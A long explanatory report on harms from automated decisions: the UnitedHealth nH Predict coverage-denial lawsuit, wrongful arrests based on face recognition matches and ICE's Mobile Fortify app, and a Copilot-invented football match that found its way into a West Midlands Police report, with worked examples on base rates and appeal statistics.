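Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care for most of July, while he had physical therapy, and then stopped. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that his therapist's notes still recorded paralysis and weakness when UnitedHealth stopped paying, and that his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. They want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict.

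The plaintiffs made seven claims under state law: breach of contract, breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence, unfair and deceptive insurance practices, and unfair competition. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let only the first two go ahead in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He held that federal Medicare law, which overrides state rules on the same subject, ruled out the other five.

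Patients must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came near the end of the process to keep them out of court. A judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so Tunheim did not find that UnitedHealth had done either of these things. The company denies both.

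The two surviving claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions about care. The plaintiffs say that software made them instead. Ziegler (2026), in the law review article *AI-Generated Denials*, explains the allegation through the case of one plaintiff, Carol Clemens. She had trouble eating, talking and walking when UnitedHealth decided that more rehabilitation was not medically necessary, and she claims that no person made that decision. An independent reviewer, Livanta, later rejected her appeal, but the contract question is who made the original decision.

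A ruling on that question may not establish whether nH Predict is accurate. The insurer had promised the plaintiffs a decision by people, so the outcome could depend on whether doctors really made the decisions, however good or poor the predictions were.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to first address only whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which documents the company had to produce. The District Court's *Order* (2026) covers much of the evidence that would show how closely staff had to follow the tool.

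| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017 | Documents on compliance with general medical standards |
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other NaviHealth employees |
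| Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought NaviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations into other algorithms |

The company must also identify staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential members of the class, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The firm says these materials will not be public. The evaluations could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. Without the code and data, the plaintiffs' experts will find it harder to test the predictions themselves, though they may learn about any tests the company ran.

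Elkins cited a 2024 US Senate subcommittee report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. This is strong evidence that something changed, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the reviewers and procedures NaviHealth also brought. Elkins expressly left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

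Since then the parties have mostly argued about evidence and deadlines. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company had until 30 March to produce the documents but said it needed longer to collect nearly nine years of records, and Elkins gave it until 29 April. In May the District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case should proceed as a class action to 14 September.

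In August the two sides disputed whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from using a lawsuit to challenge a price filed with a regulator. The company wanted to use it against the argument, made in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that one measure of the harm is how much customers overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by people. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had waited too long, but Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September and moved the expert deadline again, to 14 October, according to the District Court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

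When UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later, the court had not yet certified a class. Three of the plaintiffs, Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull, had died since joining the case.

### Does a 90% reversal rate mean a 90% error rate?

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on their belief that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal or by an administrative judge. They cite no source for this belief. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, the 90% can only refer to appealed denials, because denials that patients accept are not reversed.

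The 0.2% figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act. The plaintiffs also cite a senator's statement that appeals reverse over 80% of denials of prior authorization, which is closer to what others report. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* reports that patients appealed only a small portion of such denials in 2024, and 80% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. UnitedHealth responds that the plaintiffs' figures appear to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market and denies that they are true of its own decisions.

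Even an accurate reversal rate would not show how many denials were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them, and reviewers who always decide correctly reverse 18. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong could be 20% or 90%.

| | If 20% of denials are wrong | If 90% of denials are wrong |
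|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 18 | 18 |
| Correct denials | 800 | 100 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 2 | 2 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong denials that nobody appeals | 182 | 882 |

In the first case, patients with a good claim are much more likely to appeal, 9% of them compared with 0.25% of the others. In the second, everyone is equally likely to appeal, at 2%. More generally, let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrongly denied patient appeals, and *b* the chance that a correctly denied patient does. The share of appeals that succeed is

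*e* × *a* / (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*).

This equals *e* only if *a* and *b* are the same (or if every denial is wrong, or none is). *a* may be larger, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal and lawyers are more willing to help them. But the patients who most need care may also be the least able to fill in forms, as the plaintiffs argue. If that effect were strong enough to make *a* smaller than *b*, the true error rate would be higher than the reversal rate.

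Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach an administrative judge. If that is true, some reversals show only that the company chose not to argue. Denials upheld on appeal can also be wrong. Livanta upheld the denial of Millam's care before a judge overturned it. And a wrong denial doesn't necessarily mean the prediction was wrong, and the count of reversals leaves out patients whose stays the insurer approved.

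The plaintiffs' own appeals had mixed results. Darlene Buckner won coverage for a nursing facility within about a day. Glennette Kell won one appeal in September 2023 and lost another two weeks later. Lokken and Clemens lost theirs, and Perry lost two over his nursing-home stay. These cases are too few to show how often appeals succeed, and they were chosen for a lawsuit. The plaintiffs also allege that patients rarely stay more than 14 days before denials begin. That claim may not hold for patients in general, because it comes from STAT, where a lawyer was describing her own clients, who already had disputes.

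The example also shows why an insurer can keep making the same mistake. If 20% of its denials are wrong, it learns of only 18 of the 200 mistakes. The other 182 patients go home or pay the bill themselves, and the insurer records their claims as closed without a complaint. If each wrong denial saves $10,000, and losing an appeal costs only the care the insurer already owed, the insurer saves $2 million and pays back $180,000, so it has little financial reason to look for the other mistakes.

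The insurer could still notice a problem if someone compared the 18 successful appeals with the predictions. Kell received a second denial the day before the reviewer announced that she had won her first appeal. The records of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board may show whether anyone at the company checked if cases like hers had predictions in common.

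## Face recognition matches treated as proof of identity

A police search of a face database can lead officers to someone with no connection to the case. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. The police had found her through face recognition software. She says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody.

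### How a search produces a name

Police start with a probe image, a picture of the person they want to identify, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. It does this with a neural network that has learned from many labelled photographs to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The numbers don't stand for recognisable features such as the width of a nose.

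The database holds a template for every stored photograph, and the software compares the probe's template with each of them. One common method treats two templates, *a* and *b*, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the arrows. The answer is 1 if the arrows point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are nearly at right angles. Suppliers convert it into a similarity score on their own scale, such as a percentage or a number up to 1,000.

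The software then ranks the stored faces by score and returns the top ones. Some systems return a fixed number of candidates, so a search set to return 20 will produce 20 faces even if the culprit isn't in the database. Others return everyone above a threshold. If the culprit is in the database, their face may still not come first. It can appear deep in a list of dozens or hundreds, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested. (The ACLU is the American Civil Liberties Union, a rights organisation.)

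Unlocking a phone with your face is a much easier problem than a police search, because the phone compares your face only with its owner's. If strangers' faces match one time in a million, a thief who picks up the phone will almost certainly fail to unlock it. A police search makes millions of comparisons, so that rare error has millions of chances to occur.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% probability

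Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that police search a database of ten million people and the software wrongly matches one stranger in every million comparisons. The search will return about ten strangers. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database half the time, and that the software then finds them 90% of the time. On average, a search returns 0.45 culprits and 10 strangers, so about 4% of the people returned are the culprit.

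More generally, let *N* be the number of people in the database, *f* the false match rate, *p* the chance that the culprit is in the database and *h* the chance that the software then finds them. The share of candidates who are the right person is about

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + *N* × *f*).

The same software gives very different results as the database grows.

| People in the database | Strangers returned per search | Share of candidates who are the right person |
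|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4% |
| 200 million | 200 | 0.2% |

A larger database is also more likely to contain the culprit, which the table doesn't account for. But even if the culprit were always among the ten million and the software always found them, only one in 11 candidates would be the culprit.

The top candidate is more likely to be the culprit than anyone else on the list. Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of searches and, when present, ranks first 80% of the time. The top candidate would then be the culprit in 40% of searches. That would be impressive for a database of ten million faces, but an officer who always arrested the top candidate would arrest an innocent person in the other 60%.

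A similarity score measures how alike two face templates are, so a pair of photographs gets the same score whether the database holds ten thousand people or ten million. The probability that the photographs show the same person also depends on how many strangers could have scored as high, and on whether the culprit is in the database at all. If three different people score 93%, 92% and 91% against the same probe image, those scores can't be their probabilities of being the culprit, because at most one of them is.

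A search that narrows ten million people to about ten can still be very useful to a detective who then checks which of them was in town.

### Good photographs and poor ones

The real false match rate depends heavily on the photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms. In 2018 it reported that the best one failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million portraits, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% in a NIST test with 12 million people.

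Software can also be better than most people at comparing two faces. In a 2018 study led by NIST's Jonathon Phillips, people and four algorithms judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best algorithm did about as well as trained forensic examiners and far better than students.

The low error rates in NIST's searches measure only how often the software misses someone who is in the database. NIST separately measures how often it returns a stranger when the culprit isn't there. The portraits were also mostly taken face-on in good light, whereas a security camera may catch a blurred or shadowed face from above, which gives the software less information for telling people apart. If a poor image raised the false match rate in the example to one in 100,000 and cut the chance of finding the culprit to 50%, a search of ten million people would return about a hundred strangers.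 Only one candidate in 400 would be the right person.

Error rates can also differ greatly between groups. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on an algorithm that UK police use. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* gives the false positive identification rates, meaning how often a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a match. In some circumstances, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for black people and 9.9% for black women. A barrister from the chambers is acting for Alvi Choudhury. After a false match, police arrested him in January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles from where he was.

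Such large gaps are not inevitable. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in NIST's latest tests. But a police force may use a different algorithm, and an officer who receives a name may not know which one produced it.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search that led to Lipps while investigating a similar fraud. They searched the photographs on fake identity cards that suspects had used, not a picture of the woman in the bank. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained this at a press conference covered in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had also included the surveillance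 photos.

As Zibolski pointed out, someone who uses a fake card isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. If the fraudsters had put a photo of Lipps on the card, the software could have matched her correctly, but the match would not have been evidence that she had ever entered the bank.

West Fargo's police chief described the software's result as a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that his department uses Clearview AI, which requires police to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence photo and social media accounts, and she became a suspect. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother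 jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that the charging documents then credited the software with identifying her as the woman in the surveillance videos. According to Zibolski, nobody had yet run a search on the images from those videos.

Police could have checked where Lipps was at the time of the fraud. They knew she lived in Tennessee, but her lawyers said they had seen no sign that anyone looked into whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Her defence lawyer asked her for her bank records, which showed cigarette purchases in Tennessee while the fraud was happening in Fargo. Somebody else could have used her card, but the records were still better evidence of where she had been than her resemblance to a woman on a video.

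West Fargo's detectives had the same match but charged nobody because they didn't have enough evidence, so the match alone doesn't explain why Fargo went ahead with charges.

Fargo police sent the case to the county's prosecutors, who decided there was enough evidence to charge Lipps. Zibolski later admitted that police had overlooked some steps, but noted that the prosecutors had reviewed the case, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Lipps spent more than three months in jail in Tennessee before officers took her to North Dakota. Zibolski said his department could have resolved the matter sooner if someone had told it she was in the county jail. The jail released her on Christmas Eve.

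In March 2026 Zibolski apologised to the public, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. In September Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). The city has since asked the judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

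### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

Dillon's complaint describes in more detail how police treated a match, though no court has yet ruled on its allegations. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times.

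An officer had photographed the security footage with his phone as it played on a computer screen. The pictures showed a partly shadowed face turned away from the camera. O'Connell sent images from the footage to other police agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face search. According to O'Connell's notes, the sergeant reported that Robert Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features".

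The ACLU alleges that the sergeant didn't say how many other candidates the search had returned, how they had scored or how poor the images were. FACES, the statewide system the office uses, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. O'Connell could not tell from the 93% alone whether Dillon was the only plausible candidate or one of many, and there is no indication that he asked.

Dillon was a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell called him the day the result arrived. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

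In January 2024 the manager picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, a search of licence-plate reader records found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The man in the footage had apparently ordered online or through an app, so the restaurant's records might have identified him, but the complaint alleges that police never requested them.

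At the end of July, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. The application left out the plate search, Dillon's denial and scar, the distance to his home, and the manager's description of the man as a regular.

Some of the omitted evidence was fairly weak, since plate readers don't record every car and guilty people also deny their crimes. The manager's description was much harder to reconcile with the arrest. She had picked Dillon as a man she often saw in the restaurant, which, if she was right, meant he regularly traveled more than 600 miles round trip to eat at that McDonald's. A judge who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the identification.

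A deputy arrested Dillon at his home in August 2024, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October. Biometric Update's article on the lawsuit, citing Gulf Coast News, says he had sent prosecutors text messages indicating he had worked as usual on the day of the crime.

### How a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

The software had already influenced the manager's choice, even though that choice looked like independent support for the match. A face search picks out candidates who resemble the culprit. Police then put the photograph of one of these candidates among "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent who resemble the candidate. The candidate therefore often looks more like the culprit than any filler does, so a witness comparing the photographs is likely to choose the candidate, guilty or not.

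Suppose, again using invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, an innocent suspect who came to police attention in some other way 10% of the time, and an innocent lookalike from a face search 40% of the time. In an ordinary line-up, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10, or 6. For someone found by a face search, it multiplies them by only 60/40, or 1.5. The first multiplier would raise a 4% chance of guilt to about 21%, but the second would raise it to only about 6%. A detective who treats the two line-ups as equally informative will greatly overestimate the case against the lookalike.

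Line-ups based on false face recognition matches contributed to the wrongful arrests of at least seven people, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU.

An officer who personally compares the two faces also has difficulty judging whether they match, because the software has already removed most of the people who look obviously different and left the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. According to the ACLU's complaint, even professional examiners had an average error rate of about 30% in simulated face recognition tasks.

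In another of the ACLU's cases, police held no line-up. Someone had impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. One recipient ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. The detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants. Williams spent six months in jail, although her social media posts could have shown that she was in Oklahoma.

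### Known mistakes and successful searches

The ACLU keeps the most widely cited count of wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States, which stood at 15 people in June 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). In April, Yu and Wessler had listed 14, including Lipps and Dillon. The newest case was Jalil Richardson's. He is a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false match. Most people in the known cases are black, though Dillon is white.

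The true number is probably higher. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest did not become public until 2026, and Yu and Wessler say police concealed the face search from the court that issued her warrant. Defendants who don't know about a search can't identify it as the cause of their arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024, is on neither of the ACLU's lists and may be a sixteenth case.

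Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many arrests began with a face search, not just how many were mistaken. James O'Neill, then New York City's police commissioner, wrote in The New York Times in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 face searches the year before, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. If a tenth of those arrests had been wrongful, that would be about 100 in one city in one year, compared with 15 known nationwide over several years. Either most such arrests were of the right person, or most of the mistakes have not been discovered, or both.

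Some face recognition searches clearly help. In 2018 a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, and would not tell police who he was. They photographed him and found his name in the state's face database. The police could take a clear picture, and because they already had the gunman in custody, a wrong name would have wasted their time but would not by itself have put a stranger in jail.

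Face recognition may have helped even Fargo's police once they searched the right images. Zibolski said in KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* that other people came to the department's attention after it submitted the surveillance photos. Those people may also be innocent lookalikes, so police need to establish where they were at the time of the crime before arresting anyone.

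### The rule that a match is only a lead

Police in Jacksonville Beach already had a rule against arresting someone based on a face recognition match alone. Since 2022, their written policy had described search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required the department to determine identity itself. But it didn't specify what evidence this required. An officer could reasonably have thought a line-up was enough, even though the line-up depended on the match.

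After the charges collapsed, each agency put the responsibility on someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. Jacksonville's sheriff, whose own sergeant had reported the "93% match", said he would probably kick out of his office anyone who brought him only a face recognition hit. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said such results are never "matches" and that the officer had been wrong to rely on one. The agencies involved were therefore familiar with the warning, but according to the complaint, no supervisor in Jacksonville Beach checked whether O'Connell had followed it.

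Fargo adopted a stricter policy the day after Zibolski's apology. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) forbids officers from arresting anyone solely because of a match or using a match as the only identification for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Officers may no longer use other police departments' searches. They should submit all the images they have of the suspect and must record how many leads the search produced. Before a case goes to prosecutors, a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match.

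This would probably have helped Lipps, but the policy still leaves some room for the same mistake because it lists a review of social media accounts among the ways to confirm an identity. Posts showing where a person was are independent evidence, but looking only at more pictures of the person's face, as Fargo's detective seems to have done with Lipps, adds very little.

Detroit and Indiana have more specific rules. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested in 2020, Detroit no longer lets officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar protection in law. Such a rule would have prevented O'Connell from treating the manager's choice as sufficient confirmation. It would not require an officer to disclose evidence against the match, such as Dillon's address.

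Courts have begun to consider arrests that rest on face recognition matches. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit alleges that the detective failed to verify the match properly, despite a department policy that treated face recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026 federal judge Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

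### Mobile Fortify

US immigration authorities have reportedly given matches far more authority than these police rules allow. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches 200 million images. It can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

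In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match in a face recognition app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

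When a face match conflicts with a birth certificate, an officer has reason to look for more evidence. The certificate has no photograph and could belong to somebody else, but the match could also be wrong. The app can take fingerprints as well, but according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of an internal government document, it offers this step when the face search finds no match. If officers follow that sequence, a false match ends the search before anyone takes the fingerprints that might reveal the error.

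During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, ICE's face recognition app returned two different names for the same woman, and both were wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports this from testimony it obtained, given by an official of Customs and Border Protection, another immigration agency. One incident can't establish an error rate, and ICE had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026. But it shows that the app's results aren't definitive, because a person can't have two identities. The officers could see the conflict only because they had two results, and a single scan would have given them one wrong name with no sign from the app that it was wrong.

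When 404 Media asked about ICE's use of face recognition in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it would not confirm or deny its methods. Under an internal document, people have no right to refuse a scan. The government keeps their photographs for 15 years even if it finds no match.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline, which runs to June 2026, records no court ruling on the app. By then, ICE was planning to give local police a face-scanning app for checking immigration status. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that more than a thousand agencies could receive it. It was unclear how the government would train their officers or whether people could challenge a false match.

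## Chatbot errors in police reports, court filings and paid advice

An officer who receives a face recognition match knows that software produced it, but when someone copies a chatbot's sentence into a report, nothing marks it as software output. Readers judge the sentence by the organisation whose name is on the report, so they may trust it far more than they would have trusted the chatbot.

### How a language model produces a false detail

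A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the program picks one of the more likely ones. The probabilities reflect patterns in the text its developers trained it on. When a fact appears many times in that text, the true continuation usually gets a high probability, which is why models reliably name Paris as the capital of France. When a fact rarely appears, the program still picks something, but the probabilities may reflect little more than what kind of word belongs in that place.

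Suppose someone asks when a foreign football club last played in Britain. A typical answer gives an opponent, a competition, a stadium and a date, and a model can produce a plausible version of each without any record of the match. If it has an 80% chance of getting each detail right, independently of the others, the whole answer has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being right. Yet readers tend to trust a detailed answer more, because a person who gives an exact date has usually looked it up.

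Training can encourage models to guess. If developers reward right answers but treat a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", a model does better on average by guessing, even with a one-in-five chance of being right. Models differ widely in how often they guess.

Chatbots such as Microsoft's Copilot can also search the web and base their answers on what they find. That prevents many errors, but a search may find nothing relevant, and the model can combine details from two pages into a claim that neither supports.

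A chatbot produces true and false statements by the same process and in the same confident prose. The chat window may show links and a warning that answers can be wrong, but people who copy a sentence into a document usually leave both out.

### A football match that never took place

In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its travelling fans. The city's Safety Advisory Group, through which police and other bodies advise the council on event safety, had recommended giving them no tickets, mainly because of what West Midlands Police had told it. The prime minister called this the wrong decision, and the home secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the police's evidence.

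Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the police had given the group a written report describing a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. West Ham played a European match at home that evening against the Greek club Olympiacos. One of Cooke's interviewees said the error had come from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

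The police sent that report after the group had already given its advice.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager runs the Copilot search and emails the result to the silver commander, who is planning the operation |
| 1 October | West Midlands officers talk to Dutch police about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam |
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally |
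| 10 October | The gold commander, who is in overall charge, sends the group's chair a letter containing inaccurate claims |
| 16 October | The group advises that away fans should get no tickets |
| 24 October | The group receives the written report with the invented match |
| 6 November | The match takes place |

The invented match therefore can't have led the group to exclude the fans on 16 October. It may have helped to keep the ban in place, since the group's chair had said the report would serve as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which is investigating the case, wrote that the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans, but the briefing can at most have underpinned the decision to keep the ban.

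Even on 24 October the match was a small part of the police's case. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only this one to AI. Most of the others exaggerated what Maccabi's fans had done in Amsterdam. For example, the police wrote that the fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. West Midlands Police had already assessed official Dutch reports that confirm this. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the police pressed it.

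A later inquiry by MPs, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), found a larger role for AI. Confidential evidence indicated that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. Some of the information in the gold commander's letter came from an AI search too, and the chair had that letter six days before the group gave its advice. So AI may have contributed to the ban through these claims rather than through the invented match.

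It's hard to say how much difference they made. The police had other reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors. The police changed their plans after the conversation with Dutch officers, and the officer who took handwritten notes of it threw them away.

### Why nobody in the force caught it

Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force didn't properly validate everything it relied on.

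The usual route might not have been enough, though, because the intelligence manager ran the Copilot search. A commander who receives a fact from an intelligence manager will naturally assume that somebody has checked it. The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, said the police's football system held nothing on Maccabi's matches in Britain because nobody had recorded any incidents at them. The lack of records was useful information for officers assessing the risk of disorder, but Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, described his staff as treating it as a gap to fill by searching elsewhere.

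Guildford twice gave MPs the wrong explanation for the error. In December he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that an officer had used Google, and said, "We do not use AI." He learned of the Copilot search three days later and wrote to correct his evidence. He had passed on what his staff told him without checking it, much as the force had done with the match. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since others in the force already knew about the Copilot search.

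Copilot's unofficial status may have helped to keep its use hidden, since someone who has used an unauthorised tool has a reason not to mention it. The force had not authorised AI and was still considering whether to allow it, according to a parliamentary debate in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that an ethics panel had questioned only weeks earlier whether the force should use AI at all.

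Guildford stepped down that January, as the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports. The IOPC is investigating him and four others but has not decided whether any should face disciplinary proceedings.

### How a chatbot's sentence gains an institution's authority

The advisory group had good reasons to trust a police report. Police have informants, databases and contacts in other forces, and they normally assess intelligence before acting on it. Police had done little or nothing to check the sentence about West Ham, but it appeared among sentences they had checked, and the group couldn't tell them apart.

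Suppose a police report makes 40 factual statements. Officers researched 36 of them, and such statements are right 98% of the time. The other four came from a chatbot answering obscure questions, and those are right 70% of the time. A reader who trusts every statement at 98% expects 0.8 errors, but the report will contain about 1.9 on average, 0.7 from the officers and 1.2 from the chatbot. If the police had marked the chatbot's four statements, the reader could have found more than 60% of the errors by checking only those. Without the marks, the reader would have to check all 40 to find the same errors.

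The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police about events in Amsterdam that were a matter of public record, but accepted that members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. That reluctance is reasonable when the partner has done its research. The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

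One officer told Cooke that the force had also drawn its main media messages from the written report, so the report's claims reached people outside the group. Someone who read those claims in a newspaper and then heard them from a police spokesperson might have taken the second account as confirmation, although both came from the same report.

The problem is more serious in trial evidence, because a witness statement is supposed to be the officer's own account. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reports that police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements in June 2026 because of concerns about accuracy. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that in October the IOPC was investigating a Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

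### Invented cases in court filings

Chatbot errors are easier to count in the courts, because judges publish their decisions and opposing lawyers look up each other's sources. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a citation is a short string of names and numbers in a fixed format. A language model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

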